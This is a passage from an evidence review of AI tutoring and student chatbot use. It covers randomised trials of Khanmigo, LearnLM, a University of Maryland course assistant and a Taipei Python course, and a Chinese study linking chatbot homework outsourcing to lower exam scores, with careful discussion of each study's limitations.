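Extra problems might well have closed the gap. Participants' average score on the missing-side problem rose from 15% before practice to 64% afterwards, although no practice problem had a missing side. Some of this rise would have happened without practice, because the researchers had excluded everyone who got the problem right at first, and some of the remaining participants had probably made a slip. Even so, the rise was about as large for people who saw only the correct answers, which suggests that three problems with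 simple feedback can teach a lot.

The tutor's questions may also have helped, because time isn't useful in itself. A person who can't see why her equation is wrong may get three more problems wrong for the same reason. The researchers predict that people with many gaps in their knowledge would still do better with the questioning tutor if both groups had equal time, but they haven't tested this. Within the tutored group, people who corrected more of their errors with the tutor's help scored higher on the test, but they may also have been quicker to understand.

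NUMI comes closer to comparing pupils over equal time, because every pupil had the same lesson. Pupils with AI and the rule spent only about a minute longer on Exercise 1 than pupils with the rule alone, and did three fewer questions. Their gain of 0.07 SD was much smaller than the 0.24 SD for the fence tutor. Lost practice is only one possible reason, because the studies also differ in the students' age, the test and when it was given. Still, in a lesson of fixed length, a questioning tutor takes time from something else.

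The people who spent longer with the questioning tutor also felt better prepared for the test than those who read explanations, by 0.52 SD. This was about twice the difference in their actual performance.

### Training students to ask for hints

In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) tried to change how students used a chatbot instead of changing the chatbot itself. They ran a voluntary four-week summer programme in probability and statistics at the University of Tehran. One group practised without AI. The other two used the same GPT-4o-mini chatbot, which would give full answers. One of these two, the guided group, first had a lesson on how to use the chatbot, then weekly reminders. Students in this group were meant to ask for reasoning before answers, take one hint at a time, check what the chatbot told them and practise actively.

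All the quizzes were unaided, and a final exam two weeks after the last quiz tested retention. The averages out of 100 were:

| | No AI | Unrestricted | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last practice assignment | 52 | 66 | 52 |
| Last quiz | 50 | 57 | 73 |
| Final exam, two weeks later | 56 | 56 | 70 |

The unrestricted group did best on the last assignment, when they could use the chatbot, but the guided group did best on the exam, without it. This is what one would expect if guided use helped students learn, but the exam results are very uncertain. The guided group scored 14.4 points higher than the group without AI (interval −2.7 to 31.1) and 14.2 points higher than the unrestricted group (interval −1.0 to 28.7).

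Small numbers and non-random groups both weaken the study. The analysis includes 37 of the 50 students who joined a group. The researchers balanced the groups by hand using first-week scores, then read the students' chats and moved four people. They moved two students who hadn't behaved as if guided from the guided group to the unrestricted group, and two from the unrestricted group to the guided group.

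They did this before looking at the later results, but it still biases the comparison. Students who ask for reasoning without being told to may be more conscientious, and those who ignore weekly reminders may be less so. With about 12 students in each group, moving four of them matters a lot. Suppose the two who joined the guided group scored 85 on the exam and the two who left it scored 50. If all four were in the final analysis, the swap alone would widen the gap between the groups by nearly 12 points, which is most of the lead.

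Amanlou and colleagues don't claim that guidance caused the higher scores. Their study gives stronger evidence that students can learn to use a chatbot differently. Even in the original groups, guided students followed an average of 3.2 of the six kinds of rule, compared with 2.4 for unrestricted students. The difference was mainly in asking for reasoning and for hints one step at a time. Few students in either group used the chatbot to test themselves.

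### Tutors with a person checking the messages

Another approach is to have a human tutor check what the AI writes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. LearnLM is a Google model with extra training for teaching, and Eedi is an online mathematics platform.

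Pupils worked through short units of multiple-choice questions. A pupil who got the first question in a unit wrong received help and then saw the same question again. About half of the pupils got a pre-written hint that addressed the wrong option they had chosen. The others chatted with a tutor, and the platform randomly assigned each conversation to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM.

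LearnLM had instructions to be brief, ask one question at a time and not give the answer. It also received an explanation of the misconception behind the pupil's choice. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it before the pupil saw it.

| | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
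| Any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first two rows mostly reflect performance, because pupils answered just after a conversation about the same question or topic. The last row is more informative because pupils answered the first question of the next unit before getting any help with it. That unit covered a new topic that built on the previous one.

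On this measure LearnLM was 10 points ahead of the hints, and the researchers are almost certain that it was better. It was also 5.5 points ahead of human tutors, but the interval for that lead runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so the two may be equally good. The researchers also describe pupils' understanding as more durable, but a pupil could reach the next unit within minutes, so the result is evidence of near transfer, not retention.

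A conversation also takes longer than reading a hint, so the extra time may explain some of the gain over the hints, as it might for the fence tutor. The difference in time is less of a problem for the comparison with human tutors, because both kinds of help were conversations.

The human tutors approved 74% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts without changing anything, and a review found only five factual errors. The tutors most often stepped in to stop the questioning from going on too long, changing about one draft in nine for this reason. One tutor described pupils who already had the answer and just wanted to leave, while LearnLM's drafts asked further questions about how they had got it. The trial therefore tested a questioning tutor with an experienced teacher to limit its questions. Without the teacher, more pupils would probably have got fed up.

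All five tutors interviewed praised LearnLM's questions. One said she used to try to identify a pupil's misconception herself, but LearnLM asked pupils why they had chosen their answer. If tutors picked up this habit and used it in conversations they handled without LearnLM, the trial would underestimate the difference between them and LearnLM.

Tutor CoPilot also works through human tutors, but gives them suggestions while they teach. Oreopoulos and colleagues summarise a randomised trial in which pupils were more likely to master topics if their tutors had the system, especially if those tutors had low ratings at the start. Tutors with the system asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. This fits the idea that guiding questions help, although the suggestions may also have improved the teaching in other ways.

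### A physics lesson without the class

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger gain. The study followed 194 students on an introductory physics course at Harvard University for two consecutive weeks. In the first week, half of the students learned a topic with an AI tutor while the others learned it in class, and in the second week they swapped. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, as measured by tests before and after each lesson, and they took less time.

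The class was a demanding comparison because students worked on problems together and then got feedback and short explanations from the lecturer. Kelly Miller, one of the researchers, told Harvard University (2024) that the result was shocking because the course was already very well taught.

The tutor, called PS2 Pal, used the same problems as the class. According to KQED, an American public broadcaster, it encouraged students to think and try for themselves before it revealed the answer. Gregory Kestin, who led the study, also gave it the feedback notes he planned to use in class, so it didn't have to work out the physics or the teaching points.

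The experiment doesn't show how much any of this contributed. Students with the tutor could go at their own pace and get an immediate reply to every question, while students in class had to share the lecturer's time. A tutor that explained everything at once might also have beaten the class. The tests came at the end of each lesson, so they didn't measure whether the students remembered more a week later.

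Harvard University reports that the researchers see such tutors as a way to introduce new material before class, leaving class time for advanced problem-solving and group work. NUMI, by contrast, was meant to help pupils revise topics for a state exam. Students who know nothing about a topic have more to gain from a single lesson, which may be one reason the effect was so much larger than NUMI's.

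### What the more successful tutors have in common

Most of the tutors with more encouraging results start from the student's own attempt. NUMI's guided solutions, the fence tutor and LearnLM all begin after the student makes a mistake, and PS2 Pal encouraged students to try first. GPT Tutor also asked for pupils' work, but only after they asked it for help. A tutor that steps in after a mistake reaches students who wouldn't have asked for help, and it can respond to their answer.

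These tutors also had a fallback for students who stayed stuck. NUMI showed worked solutions, the fence tutor gave its answer after six replies, PS2 Pal eventually revealed the answer, and a teacher monitored LearnLM. GPT Tutor, by contrast, could only give more hints. This fits the older finding that students who get too little help waste time or give up.

Their developers gave the models material to work from. NUMI checked pupils' replies against the steps of the solution, and the other tutors had the correct answer, an explanation or a teacher's notes. GPT Tutor had both solutions and teachers' notes and still produced no gain, so good material isn't enough.

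None of the experiments varied these features one at a time, and with so few studies, the successful tutors may share them by coincidence. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of withholding the answer, and neither does the comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor. Pre-written questions might even do the same job as a language model. *Turning Errors into Successes* points out that a program without AI could make students retry a problem and offer ready-made questions for common errors.

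Not all studies of other tutors find a benefit. Adak and colleagues mention Ruffle&Riley, a system in which two AI characters follow an editable teaching script. Students found it more engaging than reading, but didn't learn significantly more in the short term.

Evidence on retention is scarcer still. Adak and colleagues found 62 studies of tutors with an explicit teaching approach, but only ten measured learning in real students. Of all 88 studies in their survey, one met their standard for transfer or delayed retention. Of the experiments described here, only the NUMI trial and the Tehran course gave a delayed test, and neither found a gain clearly different from zero. The best result for transfer is that students tutored by LearnLM did better on the next topic than students given pre-written hints. The fence tutor helped people only with the kinds of problem they had practised.

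## Trials of AI tutors in schools and universities over months

Most of the experiments so far lasted a single lesson or a few weeks. A trial that runs for months can show whether students keep using a tutor and whether having one leads them to study less in other ways. In Tennessee, researchers tested a tutor that withholds answers, but pupils mostly did not use it. A trial at the University of Maryland tested an assistant that usually gave answers. Few students used it, but grades were lower in the classes that had it. A trial in Taiwan found a clearer gain, but it compared two ways of choosing practice problems rather than two kinds of help.

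### Khanmigo in remedial mathematics

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a study of Khanmigo over two school years (2024–26) in 18 middle schools, in the same Tennessee district as the NUMI trial. The pupils were behind in mathematics and already had daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes in groups of about four to eight.

In each school, the researchers randomly picked one or two of the three grades. Pupils in those grades spent the sessions practising on Khan Academy, which matched exercises to their level, and they could ask Khanmigo for help in a chat window. Khanmigo replied with hints and questions but didn't supply answers. The other grades continued as before, which in 14 of the 18 schools included using other mathematics software without a chatbot.

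The researchers compared scores on a standard mathematics test that the district gives all pupils three times a year:

| | Gain over the control group | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.02 SD | −0.05 to 0.09 |
| Second year | 0.08 SD | 0.00 to 0.16 |
| Average of both years | 0.06 SD | −0.01 to 0.13 |

A gain of 0.06 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the control group up about two places in a hundred. The yearly average could be due to chance, but the researchers' preplanned main analysis, which measured progress within each term, found a gain of 0.04 SD with an interval just above zero, so the program probably helped a little. It cost only about 15 dollars per pupil per year because the schools were already paying for the sessions.

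Practice on Khan Academy could account for the whole 0.08 SD gain in the Tennessee trial, where pupils practised for an average of 10.8 hours in the second year. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo, in which Eames and colleagues estimated that an hour of practice raised scores on the same test by 0.0047 SD on average, and by 0.0086 SD in the classes that used their time most efficiently. At those rates, 10.8 hours of practice would raise scores by between 0.05 and 0.09 SD without any AI.

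This comparison is rough because the trial's estimate of the gain per hour is consistent with anything from almost nothing to about twice the observed value. Eames and colleagues also found that weaker pupils gain less from an hour of practice, so the Tennessee pupils did rather better than one might expect. Khanmigo may have helped, but so may the supervised sessions. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed a group that used Khan Academy in the same sessions without Khanmigo.

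### What pupils typed to Khanmigo

The best evidence that Khanmigo contributed little is how seldom pupils used it. For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 pupils' messages to their exercises. Although 96% of these pupils messaged Khanmigo at least once, the median pupil did so on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

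Even an excellent tutor would have a small effect if pupils used it after only 17% of their mistakes. If a conversation with Khanmigo doubled what a pupil learned from a mistake, pupils using it at that rate would learn only 17% more from their mistakes overall.

The researchers also sorted the messages by type. The examples are close paraphrases of what pupils wrote:

| Type of message | Share | Example |
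|---|---|---|
| Short answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested request | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer." |
| Mathematical question or reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal reply or request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Unrelated to the exercise | 9.3% | a request for an essay on the history of pizza |

The short answers are hard to interpret. A pupil who types "6 x 8" may be putting in as little effort as possible, but she may also be giving exactly the answer called for, because Khanmigo's last question was how she got 48. As with funnelling, her replies don't show how much she has worked out for herself.

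In January 2026, Khan Academy made the AI tutor's chat window open by itself shortly after an exercise loaded. Pupils sent no more messages than before, whether or not they had made a mistake.

Among pupils with Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills each week improved more on the test. The number of chats made no difference once the researchers accounted for skills mastered. However, pupils chose how much to chat, and some may have chatted more because they were stuck, which could hide a benefit of chatting.

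### Sal Khan's reading of the result

Khan Academy advised the researchers about its platform and helped arrange their access to its data, but it didn't design or run the trial. Sal Khan, its founder and chief executive, argues in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that 0.14 SD is a better measure of the program's effect than 0.06 or 0.08.

The larger figure, about 0.14 SD, also comes from Oreopoulos and Low and estimates the effect of a full year in the program. Pupils left the remedial sessions once they had caught up, but the researchers kept testing them. In the second year, pupils in the program's grades spent only about 61% of their terms in the sessions, so the researchers divided the gain of 0.084 SD by this share.

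The calculation assumes that pupils kept no benefit from the program after they left. If they kept some, the effect of a full year is smaller than 0.14. Dividing also widens the confidence interval, to about 0.01 to 0.28.

The 0.084 SD that the researchers divided to get the figure includes pupils who left the sessions. They deliberately didn't single out the pupils who stayed, because that would have removed the program's successes from the comparison. Khan instead describes the figure as the gain among pupils who stayed all year, and adds that it might have been higher if the fastest improvers hadn't left.

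Khan's point about the control group is stronger. Most of those pupils had other mathematics software, so the trial compared Khan Academy with a typical remedial session, which is harder to improve on than no practice at all.

He also agrees that pupils seldom used Khanmigo, and says this is why Khan Academy has rebuilt its classroom version so that Khanmigo takes part in the practice without pupils having to open it. Schools got the new version after the trial had ended, so the trial did not test it.

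### Low use and self-selection

Younger children used an AI reading tutor even less. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials with 355 elementary school pupils, one in after-school programmes and one during the school day. Schools were supposed to give every pupil at least two half-hour sessions a week on the platform. The researchers randomly assigned some pupils to work alone and others to work in small groups with a person who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading.

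| | After-school trial | School-day trial |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used the tutor, working alone | 61% | 53% |
| Minutes a week, working alone | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra minutes a week with a helper | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Effect of the helper on reading scores | −0.05 SD | −0.13 SD |

In the school-day trial, the helpers roughly doubled the time pupils spent on the tutor, but that added only about 98 minutes over the whole study. The company behind the platform recommends at least 30 minutes a week. Neither effect on reading was clearly different from zero. Every pupil had access to the tutor, so the trials tested the effect of adding a helper and can't show whether the tutor itself taught anyone to read.

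Some children may avoid these programs because they don't help much. In *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, a mother in New Mexico recalls that when her daughter misread the word "usually", Amira, a widely used AI reading tutor, spent time on the word's meaning, which the girl already knew.

Among the pupils Robinson and colleagues assigned to work alone, those who used the tutor were more likely to be good readers already and less likely to receive special education. A simple comparison of users with non-users would therefore make the tutor look better than it was.

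*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor that could type, talk and draw on a virtual whiteboard. About 6,000 middle school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in 2025–26, and teachers assigned the problems. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all.

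The Goblins estimate is larger than the Khanmigo trial's best year, but the two studies made different comparisons. The Khanmigo trial, in Tennessee, compared all pupils in the chosen grades, including those who ignored the tutor, with all pupils in the other grades. The Goblins study compared more active users with the rest. Researchers can match pupils on earlier scores but can't easily match them on motivation, and a pupil who does her problems every week might have improved anyway, so the estimate could be too high. It could also be too low, because teachers decided who got Goblins and some gave it only to pupils who were struggling.

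Half of the pupils reached two problems a week on Goblins, which is good for educational software, but Barshay notes that only 6% used it for half an hour a week. Jing Liu, who worked on the study, thinks that pupils liked being able to talk to a cartoon version of their teacher, in several languages. Pupils probably also used Goblins because teachers assigned its problems, whereas asking Khanmigo for help was optional even during a compulsory session.

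### A course assistant at the University of Maryland

Jing Liu also led a randomised trial at the University of Maryland, reported in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026). Liu's team recruited 30 instructors, with 2,379 undergraduates between them, in autumn 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose half of the 30 to add an AI assistant to their course website. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on readings, slides and other materials the instructor selected.

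In courses where some instructors had the assistant and others taught the same material without it, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in the classes that had it. Students in those classes viewed fewer course pages (by 0.37 SD) and were active on fewer days (by 0.51 SD). Their recorded participation (discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments) was 0.90 SD lower. Homework scores were no different or lower. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college.

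These effects are very large. For comparison, the harm from GPT Base in the Turkish classes, where pupils used it throughout their practice, was about 0.2 SD.

The result is weaker across all the courses. The October version of the paper estimates the loss in grades at 0.27 SD. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, a later conference version by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, estimates it at 0.29 SD, which isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. The full sample includes comparisons between similar but not identical courses, so differences in subject and difficulty can obscure the effect. The same-course comparison avoids this but includes fewer instructors.

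The number of instructors matters more here than the number of students. All of an instructor's students share the same teaching, exams and grading habits. If an instructor grades harshly, adding more students to the class won't average that out.

Suppose the assistant has no effect, but differences between instructors make class averages vary by 0.4 SD (an invented figure). With 15 instructors in each group, chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.15 SD, and about one time in twenty it would produce a gap of 0.29 SD or more. Grouping similar courses should reduce such gaps, but with only 30 instructors, a couple of strict graders in one group could still affect the result.

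Grades are also an imperfect measure of learning. They usually combine exams with coursework, which students may have done with help from any chatbot. If quizzes and assignments count towards the grade, a student who skips them loses marks even if she understands the material. The grades therefore can't show how much of the fall, if it was real, came from students knowing less.

### Why so few users matter

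In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026), an education professor, argues that many of the paper's main claims are unsupported or wrong. Bartanen praises the attempt to run a randomised trial but notes that only about 15% of students in the classes with the assistant ever used it. About 40% of those students had just one session, and most of the use came from one or two science and technology courses. With so little use, one would expect no measurable effect.

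This objection is strong. If the assistant lowered grades only for the students who used it, 15% of students would account for the whole average loss of 0.29 SD. They would have lost about 1.9 SD each on average (0.29 ÷ 0.15), enough to take a student from the middle of the class to near the bottom. The same calculation for participation gives an implausible 6 SD.

*Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a blog post hostile to AI in schools, reports that grades were lower even among students who never used the assistant. So either the assistant affected students who never opened it, or something else lowered the grades. The post suggests that the assistant's presence on the course website made AI seem expected or permitted. Students may then have turned to ChatGPT for work they would otherwise have done themselves. Instructors who knew their students had an assistant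 may also have changed how they taught, for example by setting fewer online activities.

But non-users' grades could also be lower because the instructors with the assistant happened to grade more strictly. Participation could likewise be lower because those instructors happened to set fewer quizzes and discussions. One way to check is to look at the same instructors' grades and online activities in earlier terms.

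Bartanen also objects to calling the assistant a tutor. It had a tutoring mode that guided students towards an answer, but by default it answered directly, and only two instructors had the tutoring mode switched on at the end of the term. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about tutors that withhold answers. Liu, Sweet and colleagues make the same point in their paper, although its title refers to AI tutoring.

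Among students who did use the assistant, 73.8% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, according to the researchers' analysis. Another 11.3% were for practice or test preparation, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Most of the more successful tutors begin with that kind of help.

### Whether AI displaces other study

Liu, Sweet and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have displaced other ways of learning. In their survey, students who used the assistant were more likely than their classmates to say that they asked the instructor fewer questions about the course content and sent fewer messages. The comparison has the same weakness as the Goblins study, because students who prefer not to talk to their instructor may be more likely to use an assistant. So few students used the assistant that this displacement also can't explain most of the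 fall in participation.

Other university trials don't show the same harm. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* tested a similar assistant, also based on course materials, in an introductory marketing course and found no significant difference in performance. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, an instructor let one section of a course use AI for a semester and banned it in another. The section with AI did no better on supervised exams or final grades, but its students participated more in class. With only two sections, the time of day or the mix of students could have caused that difference.

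Together, these trials suggest that a large loss like the one reported at Maryland is probably not typical. They also provide no evidence that adding an assistant to a university course raises grades.

### Five months of Python in Taipei

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* reports the strongest positive result from a long trial. The researchers taught Python programming to pupils at ten high schools in Taipei from January to June 2025. Every pupil had the same lectures and the same chatbot, which was instructed to avoid giving answers until a pupil had made a substantial effort. Only the order of the practice problems differed.

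Half of the pupils got problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard, within each of the ten modules. For the others, software chose the difficulty of each new problem from four levels. After each problem, it updated its estimate of how well the pupil was doing, how fast they were learning and how far they could get in that module. It based the update on the number of serious attempts and the quality of the pupil's conversation with the chatbot, both judged by a language model. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems and gave the pupil the first problem from the most promising one.

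Pupils took the final exam on paper, without digital devices. Those with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher, with an interval from about 0.02 to 0.28 SD. Much of the exam covered material from weeks or months before, so it tested retention better than an end-of-lesson quiz does. The results cover 770 of the 1,047 pupils who joined. The rest dropped out, were flagged for cheating or otherwise did not meet the study's criteria. The researchers found no significant difference in dropout between the groups.

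The researchers equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, based on estimates that pupils in strong school systems gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year on general tests. That conversion doesn't mean much for a five-month course in a subject that is new to most pupils.

Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while pupils who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Pupils with the adaptive order did about as many problems as the others. But according to The Hechinger Report, they spent about three minutes longer on each problem, or roughly an hour per module compared with half an hour or less for the others. The researchers' analysis suggests that this extra time and effort accounts for almost all of the gain. They note that they didn't randomise effort, so something else could have raised both effort and scores.

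The trial doesn't show that talking to the chatbot helped, because every pupil had it. The same adaptive order of problems might have been just as effective with worked solutions or a human teacher. The trial also doesn't show that the software needed the conversations to choose good problems. The researchers' simulations suggest that the conversations were useful for this, but testing it on pupils would require comparing the system with one that adapted using only the results of each attempt.

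Pupils with the adaptive order asked for more explanations and fewer answers, as judged by a language model. The chatbot was identical for everyone, so the problems must have made the difference. A pupil who finds a problem slightly too hard can ask about the part she doesn't understand, while one who is completely lost can only ask for the answer. Developers may therefore be able to improve the conversations by working on the exercises as well as the tutor.

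### Ignored, or used as a shortcut

Developers who want students to learn can build a tutor that withholds answers, but such a tutor requires effort from students when they may have none left. One pupil in Tennessee told Khanmigo, in the researchers' paraphrase, to give the answer because there was no point in redoing a question that was already wrong. Pupils like this can get through a session without the tutor, and most did so most of the time. An assistant that answers directly avoids the argument, but it may do the work that the student needed to practise.

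The long trials suggest that low use is a bigger problem than it appears in short experiments. In a single lesson, researchers can put a tutor in front of every student, and novelty encourages students to use it. Over two years, most pupils rarely used one, even though it was free, on screen and part of a supervised session.

Withholding answers can't be the only reason for low use, because the Maryland assistant gave direct answers and attracted even fewer students. Students could already get answers from other chatbots, and may not have thought an assistant that knew the syllabus was worth a separate visit. The Taipei chatbot withheld answers, but pupils couldn't easily bypass it. They had to solve each problem before moving on, the website blocked copying and pasting, and pupils who passed earned a certificate they could use in college applications.

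None of these trials randomly assigned students to receive either hints or full answers for a whole term. A shorter experiment comes closer to that comparison. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students study for an exam with rewards for good results. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after reading alone, and some could use it from the start. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average without reducing students' reading effort, and those who had it from the start did significantly better than those who had to wait.

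## Evidence from students' own use of chatbots for homework

Researchers chose the tool in most of the trials so far, but outside trials students usually pick their own chatbot and use it at home. Two large studies from June 2026 looked for the effects of this ordinary use, one in school records from a Chinese county and the other in ten years of data from an American mathematics platform. Both found that students finished homework faster and did worse on supervised tests. Neither study randomly assigned students to use AI, so it is hard to know how much of the drop in test performance AI caused.

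### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. The researchers had up to 30 months of marks from monthly closed-book exams in seven to nine subjects, as well as scores and completion times for weekly homework, which pupils opened and submitted online.

In late June 2025, the local education bureau asked pupils when they had first used generative AI. Hardly any said they were using it in autumn 2022, but about 80% had started by the time of the survey. The most popular tools included Doubao and DeepSeek, two Chinese assistants.

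Because pupils chose whether to use AI, the researchers compared changes in scores rather than the scores themselves. For pupils who started using AI in a given month, they measured the change in scores from the month before to some later month, then subtracted the change over the same period among pupils who never started. In an invented example, pupils who start using AI fall from 100 to 82, while those who never start rise from 100 to 102. The estimated effect is −20, because the first group would presumably also have gained 2 points without AI.

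Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, such as ability, but it works only if their scores would have moved in parallel without AI. Before the adopters started using AI, the groups' scores moved almost in parallel, and their exam averages differed by about 0.2%.

These are the estimated effects, as percentages of the average among pupils who weren't using AI:

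| | Effect of adopting AI | Time since adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% | 6–10 months |
| Time per assignment | −30% (from 64 to 45 minutes) | 6–10 months |
| Monthly exams | −20% | 6–10 months |
| Entrance exam for senior high school | −24% | 2 years or more |
| College entrance exam | −18% | 2 years or more |

The loss on the monthly exams grew for about six months and then levelled off. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils needed time to learn how to hand their homework over to chatbots, and that gaps in their knowledge accumulated as they did so.

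Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, points out that the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams. Teachers wrote the monthly exams, often with questions that resembled the homework. But pupils also sat some county-wide exams, which had the same questions in every school, and adopters lost about 23% on those.

By June 2025, performance on the senior high school exam had fallen by 24% among pupils who had used AI for at least two years. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) describes this as a fall in overall performance, but the average adopter lost about 7% on each entrance exam, because many had started recently. These exams cover several years of material, so a pupil who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of it without AI.

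The evidence for the entrance exams is also weaker. Pupils sat each exam only once, so the researchers had to use a monthly exam as the "before" score. The two-year estimates come from pupils who had started using AI by mid-2023, when few people did, and these early adopters may have been unusual. On the monthly exam in June 2025, though, they had lost about as much as pupils who had been using AI for six months. This supports the researchers' view that the entrance exam loss grows with time.

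### Why the loss comes to 1.4 standard deviations

The 20% fall on the monthly exams equals 1.4 standard deviations (SD), which would move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 to about eighth from the bottom. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls this fall extraordinarily large by the standards of education research and compares it with a gain of 0.31 SD from AI tutoring in Nigeria.

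Part of the reason is that the researchers averaged each pupil's marks across all subjects. Someone who is weak in mathematics may be good at history, so these averages vary less between pupils than marks in a single subject do. The SD was about 15% of the average mark for all subjects and 26% for mathematics alone. Mathematics marks fell by 22%, or 0.84 SD, which is the better figure to compare with other studies of mathematics.

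Even 0.84 SD is a huge effect. Strömberg and colleagues note that their percentages are close to the 17% loss in the Turkish classes, but the Turkish loss was only about 0.2 SD, because those pupils' scores varied far more relative to their low average. Measured in SD, the Chinese loss in mathematics was about four times as large. A larger effect isn't surprising after months of AI use rather than one lesson, but the size of this one is a reason to check the design carefully.

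### Whether AI caused the whole loss

The results leave little doubt that many pupils used AI to do their homework, because falling ill or losing interest in school wouldn't make a pupil's homework suddenly get much better while taking 30% less time. It is less certain that AI caused all of the loss on exams, since illness or loss of interest could also lower exam scores.

Demombynes points out that something else could have both led pupils to start using AI and lowered their marks. In parts of China, many parents move away for work, and their children's achievement drops sharply. If some of these children turned to AI because nobody at home could help them, a loss caused by their parents' absence would look like an effect of AI in the study.

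Strömberg and colleagues argue that such events can't explain their results, because only five pupils who weren't using AI saw their average fall by more than 20% over six months. In 2022 and 2023, most pupils with serious troubles at home would have been among the non-users, so if large falls were common, they should have appeared in that group. Demombynes accepts that these events can't fully explain the results, but thinks the true effect could be somewhat smaller than the paper reports.

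The adoption dates are another weakness, since pupils recalled them in a single survey, in some cases almost three years later. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered for each tool, but the researchers don't know how many did. If pupils had often given a date that was too late, their scores would have started falling before the reported date, and they didn't. Dates that were too early would make the effect seem to build more slowly, but wouldn't change its eventual size.

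Some of the reported start dates look wrong. The analysis includes pupils who said they had started using AI in September or October 2022, although OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until that November. These pupils may have misremembered, or counted an older homework app as AI.

These early dates matter because the estimated loss was largest at the beginning. Five months after adoption, it was about 25% in early 2023 and about 16% in June 2025. This is the opposite of what one would expect, since AI was less capable in early 2023 and pupils in mainland China could reach ChatGPT only by getting around a ban.

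Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the loss shrank because pupils or teachers adapted. To check whether later adopters were a different kind of pupil, they followed only those who reported starting in October 2022. This group's loss shrank similarly, so a change in who used AI probably doesn't explain the trend. But those start dates are among the most doubtful in the survey, and the researchers have no data on what pupils or teachers did differently.

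The comparison group is the roughly 5,000 pupils, about a fifth of the total, who never adopted AI. That is enough for precise estimates, but by 2025 these pupils were unusual. Their family backgrounds and earlier marks were similar to other pupils', but they might have had stricter parents or cared more about learning. Some may also have hidden their AI use because their own teachers sent the survey. That would make the estimated loss too small.

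The researchers repeated the analysis with a larger comparison group, which included pupils who hadn't started using AI yet. The new estimates and their margins of error matched the original ones to two decimal places. Changing the comparison group would normally change the results at least slightly, so this check may not have worked as intended.

The pattern across subjects is also hard to explain. Adopters lost most in social sciences such as politics and geography, where their marks fell by an average of 27%. Only 30–40% of pupils said they used AI for these subjects, compared with 66% for mathematics. Since about 80% of pupils used AI at all, no more than half of adopters could have used it for politics. If only those pupils lost marks, their marks would have had to fall by at least 54% on average.

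Perhaps pupils underreported their use, or those who got used to quick answers in mathematics also stopped making an effort in politics. But if some pupils were losing interest in school for other reasons, we would also expect a loss in subjects they studied without AI.

Pupils who reported using AI for five hours a week or more lost 30%, while those who reported an hour or less lost 5%. This pattern is consistent with AI use causing the losses, but pupils chose how much to use it, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

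### Homework outsourcing

Homework outsourcing means having AI do most of the work on an assignment. Strömberg and colleagues couldn't observe this directly, so they inferred it from the time between opening an assignment and submitting it. Pupils without AI generally took at least 50 minutes, so the researchers counted AI users who took less than 50 minutes as outsourcing, and those who took less than 45 as outsourcing fully.

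Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% met the first definition and 50% met the second. Most of these pupils had high homework scores and very low exam scores. Riley says the second group had essentially stopped doing their homework independently. That reasonably describes a pupil who finishes in 20 minutes, but one who takes 44 minutes may still be doing much of the work.

The other 19% took as long as pupils without AI. They scored higher than those pupils on homework and about the same on exams. Their marks before they started using AI had been about average. Henkel takes this to suggest that they used AI for help rather than to do the work for them.

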